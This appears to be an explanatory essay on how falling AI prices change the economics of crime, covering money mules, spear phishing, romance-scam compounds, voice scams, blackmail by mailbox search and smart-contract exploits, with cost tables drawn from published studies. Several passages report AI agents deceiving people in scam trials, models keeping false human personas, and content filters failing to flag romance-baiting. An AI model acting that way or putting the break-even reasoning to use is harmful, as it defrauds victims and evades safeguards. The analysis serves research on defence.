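Payment can become less of a bottleneck, however. The software sellers of 2012 tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success, but ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand money to release them, later collected ransoms in cryptocurrency. For them, a new way to get paid probably mattered more than any fall in the cost of reaching victims.

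### Moving stolen money

Someone who steals a bank password has a harder time collecting money than someone who sells pills. A transfer to the thief's own account would identify the thief, and the bank might reverse it. Thieves therefore rely on *money mules*, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, usually for a cut. Some mules know they are helping a thief, while others believe they have found a real job. Banks close the mule accounts they detect, so thieves have to keep recruiting.

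Suppose a mule account can pass on $5,000 before the bank closes it, and a gang can recruit ten mules a month. The gang can move $50,000 a month, however many passwords it steals. If cheaper AI doubles the number of stolen passwords, the gang gains nothing from the extra ones until it recruits more mules. Rival gangs with the same surplus will compete for those mules and push up the cut that mules take. AI might help to recruit mules or open accounts under false names, but every account still has to get past a bank's identity checks and monitoring.

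### Routine administration

Criminal services also need people to keep them running. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who run services that knock websites offline for a fee, and read posts on criminal forums. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious maintenance and support, such as renting and configuring servers, dealing with confused customers, and finding new hosting whenever a legitimate company shut them out. One described spreading payments across many PayPal accounts because PayPal would restrict any account that received a lot of money.

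People able and willing to manage servers were in short supply, and a service that lost one could quickly lose its reputation and its customers. Many of these workers left because they were bored. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' summary of their study on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that people are far more likely to leave cybercrime through burnout than through the justice system. The study included only eleven interviews, all with people from one kind of low-level service, so its findings may not apply to better organised groups.

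Collier and colleagues give two reasons why this work generally hadn't been automated, even though much of it sounds easy to automate. Many groups lacked the technical skill, and the legitimate companies they relied on kept closing their accounts. AI agents that can write and run software may now make up for the lack of skill, but that gain comes from better models and would be available even at last year's prices. Agents help less with the account closures, because they still need a company that will rent them a server. In some cases, automation would also save little on labour, because forum moderators often worked for nothing or for around $20 a month.

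### How far can cheaper AI lower the total cost?

These bottlenecks put a floor under the cost of a crime. Suppose AI can take over work that makes up a share *s* of the original cost, and can do it *k* times more cheaply. If everything else costs the same as before, the total falls from 1 to

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

Computer scientists use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

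Suppose a crime costs 100, of which 60 is labour that a model can do for 1 per cent of the wage. Using the model cuts the total to 40 + 0.6 = 40.6, a saving of 59.4. If inference then gets ten times cheaper, the total falls only to 40.06, a further saving of 0.54, and even free inference would leave a cost of 40.

The initial saving can make a crime much more profitable. If the crime brings in 110, replacing the labour with the model raises profit from 10 to 69.4. The tenfold price cut then raises it to 69.94. A better model that could take over another 10 units of labour, again at 1 per cent of the wage, would lower the cost from 40.6 to 30.7, saving about 18 times as much as the price cut.

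Later price cuts become important only when AI does almost everything:

| Share of cost AI can take over | Total with AI at 1% of the wage | Total after a further tenfold price cut | Fall from the price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.6 | 40.06 | 1% |
| 90% | 10.9 | 10.09 | 7% |
| 99% | 1.99 | 1.10 | 45% |

The spam trade was far from the table's bottom row, because card fees alone could take 10 per cent or more of a pharmacy's sales, and the pharmacy also had to buy and ship the pills.

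The formula also assumes that the other costs stay constant, but competition for money mules and merchant accounts could raise them. In the example with a 60 per cent share, a 1.4 per cent rise in those other costs would cancel the benefit of the later tenfold price cut.

The exception is a task that uses so many tokens that inference is the main cost. This is most likely when each attempt is expensive and nearly all attempts fail, because the offender pays for tokens on every attempt but pays to cash out only after a success. In the earlier example of an agent run that costs $13.17 and succeeds once in 500 attempts, each success requires $6,585 of inference. If handling and cashing out each success costs another $1,000, a tenfold fall in token prices lowers the total by 78 per cent, from $7,585 to about $1,660.

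Spam sent through a hired service in 2008 had the same cost structure. The service charged just under $80 per million emails, and the sender had to spend nearly $1,000 for each sale of about $100. A large enough fall in the price of sending could have made the spam profitable.

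## Does cheap AI make fraud and phishing more profitable?

Sending a message was almost free long before AI, but answering the people who replied took labour, so scammers had to ration their attention. A model that can hold a conversation for a few cents removes much of that need.

### Why scammers wrote unbelievable emails

In an advance-fee scam, the sender promises a share of a fortune to anyone who helps pay the fees for releasing it. For years many of these emails mentioned Nigeria, although the story was so notorious that many people recognised the scam. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why scammers kept using it. A scammer loses almost nothing when someone ignores the email, but loses hours when someone replies, corresponds at length and then refuses to pay. An absurd story puts sceptical people off at the start, so those who do reply are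 unusually likely to pay.

A simple version of the calculation is

profit = *N*[*dtG* − (1 − *d*)*rC*]

Here *N* people receive the email, and a share *d* of them could be persuaded to pay. A share *t* of the people who could be persuaded reply to the story, and so does a share *r* of everyone else. *G* is the gain from someone who pays, and *C* is the cost of a conversation with someone who never does.

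Suppose a scammer emails a million people, 100 of whom could be persuaded to pay $2,000 each. A plausible story gets replies from 60 of those 100 and from 10,000 other people. An absurd story gets replies from 20 of the 100 and from 100 other people.

| Cost of a wasted conversation | Profit with the plausible story | Profit with the absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$80,000 | $38,000 |
| $0.20 | $118,000 | $39,980 |
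| $0.02 | $119,800 | $39,998 |

In this example, the plausible story becomes the better choice once a wasted conversation costs less than about $8, and the number of victims triples. Nearly all the gain comes from replacing the human correspondent with a model. Cutting the model's price by another factor of ten adds 1.5 per cent to profit.

Cheap AI also weakens the defence of wasting scammers' time. Bots posing as victims have used up 17 years of it in 2.5 million conversations, according to Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*. That is about three and a half minutes per conversation, which is a real loss to a gang that relies on human callers but hardly matters to one that uses a model to reply by text.

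### What personalised phishing costs and earns

*Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to its recipient. For *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (2023), Julian Hazell used OpenAI models to write such messages aimed at more than 600 British members of parliament. Each message cost a fraction of a cent to generate, but Hazell didn't send them, so the study couldn't show whether they would work.

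In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people, recruited mostly through universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field and were told to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive an ordinary phishing email, one written by human experts, one researched and written entirely by an AI tool, or one produced by the same tool and then checked by a person. They counted an email as successful if the recipient clicked a link in it.

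They estimated what each method would earn per hour of human work. Expected revenue per email is the click rate, times the share of clicks that lead to money, times $136, an industry estimate of the average amount stolen. They used low, medium and high conversion rates from legitimate online marketing as the share of clicks that lead to money. They then subtracted the cost of sending the email and the wage the phisher could have earned elsewhere. The table uses their wage figure for Russia, $5.47 an hour.

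| Email | Clicked | Minutes per email | Hourly profit if 0.6% of clicks pay | If 2.35% pay | If 7.9% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | 15 | −$5.10 | −$4.00 | −$0.60 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 | −$4.60 | −$2.00 | $6.10 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 | $17.90 | $94.80 | $338.60 |
| AI with human checks | 56% | 4.4 | $4.50 | $36.50 | $137.90 |

With about 25 people in each group, the click rates for the last three rows could easily be off by 12 percentage points. The profit comparison has a larger problem. The experts wrote a single email, about interdisciplinary research jobs, and sent it to their whole group, but the model counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient. If those 30 minutes are spread over 25 people, the experts' hourly profit at the medium rate rises from a loss of $2 to a gain of about $80, not far below the AI's. Heiding and colleagues reply that one email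 wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience, which is probably right. In that case, AI's advantage is that it can write a different email for each of many thousands of people, and a test on 25 students can't measure that advantage.

The 2024 AI emails cost about four cents each, several times more than Hazell's, because the tool searched the web for information about each person. The researchers judged that three-quarters of the AI-written emails from 2023 needed changes to make them credible or relevant, while none of the 2024 emails did. Phishers who adopted the newer method would have paid more per message but also earned more from it, because the emails were better.

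### When does the price of a phishing email matter?

Heiding and colleagues put the fixed cost of building their tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the Russian wage, a phisher would need to target 10,213 people to recover that sum at the medium conversion rate, and 54,123 at the low one. Free AI would lower these numbers only to about 9,960 and 47,700. If a coding agent cut the engineering work to 26 hours, they would instead fall to about 1,020 and 5,410. Better models can therefore make phishing profitable for people with smaller target lists, while cheaper tokens barely change the number of targets needed.

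The borrowed conversion rates may be too high. Only one in 376 visitors to Storm's pharmacy site tried to buy anything, which is less than half the low rate used here. The click rate may also be too high. Heiding and Lermen later tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers, and it succeeded with 11 per cent of them (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). The messages and the audience were different, so the lower figure doesn't show that people had become more careful.

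Suppose 11 per cent of recipients click and one click in 376 earns the phisher $136. The average email then earns four cents but costs five, four for AI and one for the internet domains that phishers have to keep replacing because of spam filters. A tenfold fall in AI prices would cut the cost to 1.4 cents and make the email profitable. The price of AI can therefore determine whether mass spear phishing is profitable, but only when few people fall for it and nobody has to spend even a minute on each email.

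Much of that saving may already have happened. If the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured has held for this task since late 2024, the AI work that cost four cents at that time now costs less than a fifth of a cent. Replacing a domain costs more than that, so further cuts would save the phisher very little.

### Who does the work in a scam compound?

Longer frauds use far more labour. In *romance-baiting*, a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Low-level scammers made up 115 of them, and most of these were survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

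The work has three stages. Operators first send large numbers of opening messages and sort the replies. They then spend weeks winning the trust of the people they select. Once a victim trusts them, the operators must hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who extracts the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages. The remaining 13 per cent handled the last stage, as well as management, technology and money laundering.

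Operators still filter victims, as Herley's theory predicts, but through conversation rather than an absurd opening story. They ask early about a person's job, family, daily routine and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to the time and labour needed to build trust. If a model did that work, the compound could keep talking to many of the people it now drops. It would then have more trusting victims than its specialists could handle, and the specialists would probably still choose the richest. Cheaper conversation would therefore widen the pool of worthwhile victims fully only if the specialists' stage also became cheaper.

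All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward described using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, polish their style and draft replies. None reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model access. This is unusually direct evidence that the price of inference was limiting the replacement of workers with AI, though in a business that was already very profitable.

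Translation and drafting tools can widen the pool of potential victims even when humans do the typing. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar and used software built on American AI models. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records smuggled out of the centre show about 50,000 targets in a month, from at least 17 countries, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a security guard in Poland and a student in Indonesia. These three don't look like the rich, carefully selected victims of a targeted attack. The records come from a single worker and don't show how many of the targets lost money.

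### Can a model win as much trust as a person?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could carry out the trust-building stage of a scam. Of the 36 volunteers they recruited, four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22. Over seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, mostly running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but participants believed both were human. Both followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks but limited to platonic conversation.

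On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants to install it, and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent. Participants also gave the AI higher scores for trust (*p* = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

In a group of 22, the compliance figures correspond to about ten people agreeing to the AI's request and four to the human's. Every participant received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many agreed to both. On a standard exact test for paired answers, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The human partners also recommended a different kind of app, a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had earlier said it had helped improve. Some participants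 may have installed the AI's app as a favour to a friend.

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their normal duties. Scammers with months of practice and a quota to meet might have done better. The experiment is good evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly deception for a week, but much weaker evidence that it could outperform a professional scammer.

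### An operator against a model

The insiders' claim about cost can be checked with a rough calculation. No reliable figure for the cost of a compound worker is available, so it helps to ask how cheap a worker would have to be to compete with a model. The assumptions are:

- The conversation lasts 28 days, with 40 messages a day from the victim and 40 replies, each about 30 tokens long.
- Before each reply, the model processes that day's conversation and 3,000 tokens of instructions, summaries and earlier messages.
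- Other calls to the model, such as those that write the summaries, double the total. There is no discount for caching and no lengthy reasoning.
- An operator runs 20 such conversations at once in a 12-hour shift, which means a reply every 54 seconds, and works all 28 days.

The model uses about 9.4 million input tokens and 67,000 output tokens, and the operator spends the equivalent of 1.4 days on each conversation. The cost calculation uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

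| Model | Cost of the conversation | Daily cost at which an operator is equally cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | $29 | $21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.97 | $0.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $19 | $14 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $78 | $56 |

A worker paid the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour would cost $66 a day, more than any of these models. The compound's cost for a coerced worker is food, lodging, guards and payments to traffickers, minus the inflated charges it recovers from the worker. If that comes to $10 a day, the conversation costs $14 in labour. This is half the cost of using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fits what the insiders said, but 14 times the cost of using GPT-6 Luna. Prices have therefore fallen far enough that an offender who can use a model as cheap as Luna would spend less on it than on coerced labour.

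Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, reach a similar result by experiment. They had AI agents attempt romance scams in a simulated online world with a dating site, a social network and email. Moderately sized open-weight models could do the work for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. Very small models weren't capable enough, and frontier models' safeguards held. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the researchers ran 19 models ten times each. In 21 runs the model succeeded in sending an email that asked for a bank transfer, and those runs cost about $0.20 each in model fees. The simulated victims were programmed to cooperate, so the test measured whether a model could complete the steps, not whether anyone would have paid.

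A compound might still be able to use the frontier models despite their refusals in that test. Gressel and colleagues found that hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all kept up a human persona when told to, and that commercial content filters failed to recognise romance-baiting conversations. Weeks of friendly messages contain little that looks harmful, and a human specialist can send the message that asks for money.

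Suppose one conversation in 200 ends with a victim losing $50,000. The average conversation then brings in $250, and replacing a $14 operator with a $1 model saves about 5 per cent of revenue. The saving matters more when victims are poorer. At the same success rate, a successful scam must yield at least $2,800 to cover the operator's time, but only $194 to cover the cost of Luna. If the specialist and the laundering cost another $1,000 per victim, the minimums rise to $3,800 and about $1,200. It would become profitable to spend several weeks on people with a few thousand dollars in savings, but a further tenfold price cut would lower the minimum only to about $1,020.

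Other small expenses start to matter at these prices. Gressel and colleagues report that operators often set up dating and social media profiles with purchased identities, which cost $70 to $100 each. If a platform closes a profile after 50 conversations, the identity adds $1.40 to $2 to the cost of each conversation, more than Luna adds.

It isn't clear how far scam compounds have replaced workers with AI. Eric Huber of TD Bank showed several of the compounds' tools at a security conference in August 2026, including one that drafts replies from a victim's profile. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), he stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" and don't automate it. A month later, iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found romance scams in which AI ran the conversations and a human stepped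 in briefly to make them seem authentic. Both could be true, since scam operations vary widely. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes scam centres in prisons, rented flats and villas as well as compounds. A small group in a flat, with no captive workforce, has more to gain from a cheap model than a compound does.

### Voice and video

Speech uses more computing than text, and a human caller can talk to only one person at a time. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) tested agents on a set of phone scams, and the agents completed 36 per cent of attempts. One scam, which moved cryptocurrency out of a victim's account, succeeded 40 per cent of the time, took 122 seconds and cost $0.12. Failures came mainly from transcription errors and, in some scams, from complicated bank websites. The results show that an agent could carry out the steps of a scam,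 but they give little indication of how many strangers would comply.

That scam cost about six cents a minute. OpenAI now charges five cents a minute for voice, so the price of voice has fallen far less than that of text, although the six-cent figure, from 2024, also covers the agent's actions on websites. At five cents a minute, an hour of AI speech costs $3. A coerced worker who costs $10 a day and spends half of a 12-hour shift talking costs $1.67 per hour of speech, while a worker paid the Russian wage costs about $11. AI is already cheaper than the paid worker, and a tenfold price cut would make it cheaper than the coerced worker too.

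The price of AI speech could also limit mass calling. A million one-minute conversations would cost $50,000, compared with just under $80 for a million spam emails in 2008. If each success brings in $500, one-minute calls break even at one success in 10,000, and a tenfold price cut would lower that to one in 100,000. But the price matters much less if offenders use a recording or a text message to find the people who respond and pay for AI speech only with them, which avoids most of the expense.

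Video is probably the most expensive medium per minute, but romance scammers need very little of it. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, operators used face-swapping software for short calls that "verified" their persona, or had a real person stand in. If the computing for such a call costs $3 an hour, the call lasts ten minutes and one conversation in 50 gets that far, video adds one cent to the cost of the average conversation. For these calls, making the face more convincing therefore matters much more than making it cheaper. Computing costs would matter more in a fraud that relied on live video with every target.

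### From volunteers to real victims

Neither main experiment observed a theft. The phishing study counted clicks, and Heiding and colleagues note that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high. Gressel and colleagues counted app installations. Storm's emails were far better at getting people to run a program than to buy something, so the 46 per cent installation rate in Gressel and colleagues' study is not a reliable estimate of how many people would transfer their savings.

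Consent could have biased the results in either direction. Volunteers in the phishing study expected emails from the researchers and had supplied facts that helped the tool find them. But 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their $5 reward within a week, so some may never have seen the message. In the trust experiment, participants had to keep talking for a week. Real scammers lose many people in the first few messages, and the experiment couldn't measure whether AI would lose fewer.

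The gains may also fade as people get used to these scams. Amerhauser and Goodwin cite a survey in which 57 per cent of adults worldwide reported experiencing a scam in 2025. When Gressel and colleagues told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but it could also mean that people notice the signs but need a reason to take them seriously. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits in their model may last only until people and companies adapt.

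Companies can adapt by using AI to detect phishing. In the phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are far too few to show how often such a filter would block legitimate mail, and offenders would test their emails against any widely used filter. Still, a filter that performed this well would cut the expected revenue of an AI-written email at the medium conversion rate from $1.72 to under five cents, less than it cost to send. If AI were ten times cheaper, the same email would cost 1.4 cents and make a profit of about three cents despite the filter.

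## Does cheap AI make hacking and extortion more profitable?

The price of AI is more likely to matter in hacking than in fraud, because a single hacking attempt can take hours of agent work and most attempts find nothing. Hacking also tends to have a high fixed cost. Before anyone can profit from a software flaw, someone has to find it and build an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a machine or steal from it.

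### Why attackers concentrate on popular software

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack to a gang that wants money as

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The last term depends little on how many people use the software, because an analyst has to understand a program before finding a flaw in it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Popular programs cost more to attack because they are better defended, but a program with a thousandth of the users isn't a thousand times cheaper.

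Suppose an attacker earns an average of 50 cents per affected user. If an exploit for a program with 10 million users costs $500,000 to develop, the profit is $4.5 million. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users would bring in only $5,000, so it would lose money if it cost $10,000 to develop. If a model could develop it for $500, the profit would be $4,500, and a thousand such programs would be worth as much as the popular one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument about poorly maintained systems that attackers have so far had little reason to study.

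The equation also explains why gangs make the same demand of everyone. They can use ransomware on almost any computer without looking at its contents, because most people want their files back. Some victims would pay much more to protect their secrets, but finding those secrets takes hours of reading, which is too much work for a gang with thousands of victims. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model could raise the profit per exploit by doing this reading, as well as lower the cost of finding flaws.

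Token prices affect these two savings differently because the exploit is a fixed cost, while reading files adds a cost for each victim. The price of inference therefore affects profits however large the attack becomes.

### Searching stolen files

As a test, Carlini and colleagues searched for passwords in half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool cost about $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its results were wrong. Two cheap models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $60 to $100. With a model, the researchers found over 600 passwords, and less than 5 per cent of the results were wrong.

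The researchers calculate that the model is worth using if a password is worth more than 40 cents, or a credit card number more than $4.48, as long as nobody has to be paid to weed out mistakes. Based on the rounded figures, the threshold for passwords seems slightly lower, since the extra $58 to $98 bought about 300 more passwords, at 20 to 33 cents each. But the researchers warn that people emailed passwords far more often in 2001 than they do now. A modern archive would contain fewer, and each would cost more to find.

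The model's advantage was much larger in some other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords, while the model's results changed by at most 6 per cent. Poor tools had given people who write in those languages some accidental protection, which better models remove.

To test blackmail, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one employee's full mailbox at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague. No cheaper model did this reliably, and processing the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000 would be $20 per mailbox, but $3,000 for the one secret. The test couldn't show whether the employee would have paid that much to keep the affair secret.

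### Which of these attacks are affordable now?

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged that all of their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI ability fell 5- to 10-fold a year. If that rate has held, the same ability has become 13 to 38 times cheaper in the 19 months since May 2025. The last column of the table applies that range, which is an extrapolation because Gundlach and colleagues' measurements stop in November 2025.

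| What the model looked for | Total cost | Finds | Cost per find | Cost per find at late-2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating talk in 680 phone recordings | $15 | 3 | $5 | $0.13–$0.39 |
| Serious flaws in 200 browser extensions | $270 | 3 | $90 | $2–$7 |
| Private financial documents among a million web images | $10,000 | 12 | $833 | $22–$65 |
| An affair in the Enron emails | about $3,000 | 1 | $3,000 | $78–$234 |

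List prices have also fallen. GPT-6 Luna can probably match Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in the extension test, and if so, the fall is about thirtyfold.

The table leaves out the password search because it already ran on the cheapest kind of model. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) lists a small Google model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens in mid-2025. Luna costs about the same. Prices for the cheapest models have hardly changed, so the search costs about as much as it did then. If an offender gets more out of it today, that is because the models have improved.

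The cost of searching for an affair has fallen most in absolute terms. Searching 150 mailboxes now costs around $100, so the search would pay for itself if the blackmail brought in more than that on average, which no longer looks very difficult. The offender would still have to steal 150 people's mail first.

The browser extensions each had fewer than 1,000 users, so at $90 per serious flaw, an attacker would have needed to make more than nine cents per user to break even. Carlini and colleagues compared this with *bug bounties*, which companies pay to people who report flaws. The average bounty for this type of flaw was $501 at companies with millions of users, so a flaw affecting a few hundred people can't be worth much.

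Besides paying for tokens, the researchers had to check all 54 flaws the model reported by hand, and only 19 were real. If each check takes ten minutes and the checker's time is worth $20 an hour, checking adds $180, for a total of $450, or $150 per serious flaw. With tokens 30 times cheaper, the total is $189, or $63 per serious flaw. Another tenfold cut in token prices would then save only 4 per cent, whereas a model that could test its own findings would remove most of the $180.

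In another test, a model operated a bank's website from inside a customer's hijacked session. This used about a million input tokens, which cost $3 then and would cost $0.10 on Luna. But the real bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, which would stop the theft at either price.

### Scanning smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules. The code is often public, and a flaw can let a stranger withdraw the money directly. Researchers can therefore run an exploit on a simulated copy of the blockchain and see exactly how much it would steal, which isn't possible for most software.

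Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in a project for Anthropic. They first built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models produced working exploits for 207 of them, which stole $550 million in simulation. The researchers point out that this doesn't show whether such attacks would be profitable, because they had chosen contracts they knew were vulnerable. A real attacker also has to pay for the searches that find nothing.

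So they also searched contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 that issued a standard type of token and had recent trades, published code and at least $1,000 available to trade. In October 2025, running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract, and turned up two new flaws worth a combined $3,694. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and was worth $1,847, a net gain of $109.

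If searching a contract costs $1.22 and an exploitable flaw yields $1,847, the search breaks even when the agent can exploit a flaw in one contract in 1,514. The agent found one in 1,425, so the margin was only 6 per cent. A tenfold fall in price would move the break-even point to about one in 15,100. At the rate the agent achieved, a flaw would need to yield only $174, down from $1,738, to cover the cost of finding it. Contracts holding a few hundred dollars, which the researchers left out, would become worth searching.

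Two finds are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400 to one in 12,000. If flaws are worth $1,847 on average, repeating the search at 2025 prices could be expected to make almost $10,000 at the highest rate and lose about $3,000 at the lowest. At a tenth of the price, it would make at least a small profit across the whole range. This is the clearest example in the research so far of a price cut that could make a doubtful crime reliably profitable.

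The profit may not last long once other people have the same idea. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous rescuer got to the other contract first and returned the money to its owners. The table shows how rivals and other costs would change the result. Its figures for the laundering fee (20 per cent) and for building the agent ($2,000) are invented.

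| Profit from searching 2,849 contracts | At 2025 prices | At a tenth of 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $218 | $3,346 |
| A better model finds twice as many flaws | $3,912 | $7,040 |
| Rivals take half of the money first | −$1,629 | $1,499 |
| Rivals take half, and laundering costs 20% of the rest | −$1,998 | $1,130 |
| The same, with $2,000 to build the agent | −$3,998 | −$870 |

In the last row, the cheaper version would break even if it searched about 5,000 contracts, while at 2025 prices every extra contract would add to the loss. But low prices also attract more attackers. If ten attackers each spent $348 on the same search and had an equal chance at the $3,694, each would expect to take in about $369 and make almost no profit, much as in Herley and Florêncio's crowded phishing market.

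Speed would help an attacker more than free tokens. One of the two flaws would have yielded about $2,500 in October, but nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money. Gervais and Zhou estimated from past thefts that someone who acts on a flaw immediately beats the eventual attacker 86 to 89 per cent of the time, but someone who waits a week does so only 6 to 21 per cent of the time.

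### Cheap models for searching, good models for stealing

How much an offender should spend on a model depends on whether they already know where the flaw is. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested finding flaws and exploiting them separately, using 541 real thefts from smart contracts. In the detection task, the agent had to name the faulty function and the type of flaw. In the exploit task, which used 200 cases, the researchers gave the agent that information and measured what share of the original thief's profit it could capture.

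| Model | Flaws identified | Cost per case | Share of profit captured | Cost per case | Total captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 22.6% | $0.05 | 36.6% | $0.37 | $44.7 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | $0.59 | 42.3% | $4.45 | $45.5 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | $1.30 | 43.7% | $2.39 | $57.4 million |

In the exploit task, the open-weight model came close to the best hosted models at a fraction of the cost, but the saving would matter little to a thief. Running all 200 cases cost $74 with DeepSeek and $478 with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 brought in $12.7 million more for the extra $404. The price of inference is irrelevant when an attacker already knows that a contract is vulnerable and that it holds a lot of money.

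Searching is different because the price of inference can determine which model is most profitable. Suppose one contract in 1,000 has a flaw worth $1,847, the average that Xiao and colleagues found. Checking 1,000 contracts costs $50 with DeepSeek and $1,300 with GPT-5.5. After allowing for missed flaws and failed exploits, the expected takings are about $153 with DeepSeek and $303 with GPT-5.5, so only the DeepSeek search is profitable. If both models became ten times cheaper, the expected profit would be $148 with DeepSeek and $173 with GPT-5.5. A price cut can therefore lead offenders to switch to a better model, which victims would notice as an increase in the offenders' ability.

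False alarms could change this calculation. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure how often a model would report a flaw in a sound contract, because every contract in the benchmark had one. Each false alarm leads to a wasted exploit attempt, which costs 37 cents with DeepSeek. If more than about 28 per cent of sound contracts produced false alarms, the DeepSeek search would lose money at current prices.

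Cheap models may also miss the most valuable flaws. In Gervais and Zhou's tests on 36 contracts that attackers had already robbed, the cheaper models succeeded in about one in six attempts, at one or two cents per attempt. Premium models succeeded in just over half, at $3.59 per attempt. But one contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that the agents could have taken, and only OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro exploited it. The researchers estimate that if one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, an attacker profits once a flaw is worth about $6,000, while a defender would need a flaw worth ten times as much.

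Tests on ordinary websites show the same gap between finding a target and attacking it. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes tests on copies of ten flaws that had affected real companies. Three models from 2025 each solved the same nine. Each success cost between less than $1 and $10, including failed runs. When the agents had to search the whole group of sites without a specific target, they found fewer flaws, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

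Goldman (2026) writes in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* that the models did for under $50 what would typically cost close to $100,000 with human researchers. The larger figure seems to come from bug bounties. The bounties that Wiz Research and Irregular list total $92,300, including $12,000 for the flaw that the models failed to find. A bounty reflects what a flaw is worth to the company that has it, so the total is a poor measure of the human labour the models saved. The $50 also excludes costs such as developing the agent and paying a person to supervise it.

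The companies also tried an agent on a real incident. It made about 500 tool calls over an hour and found nothing, because it kept attacking the pages the investigators had given it to start from. A human started again with a wider search and found the cause in about five minutes. Cheaper tokens would have reduced the cost of the agent's attempt, but it would still have missed the cause.

### Cheaper models or better ones?

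Most of the recent growth in how much AI could steal has come from more capable models. Xiao and colleagues tested frontier models in simulation on thefts that took place after the models' training data ended, and found that the amount the models could steal had doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. They attribute this to better tool use, error recovery and persistence on long tasks. The dollar figures are erratic because two vulnerabilities made up 92 per cent of the value, but the share of thefts that the models could reproduce also rose, from 2 to 56 per cent.

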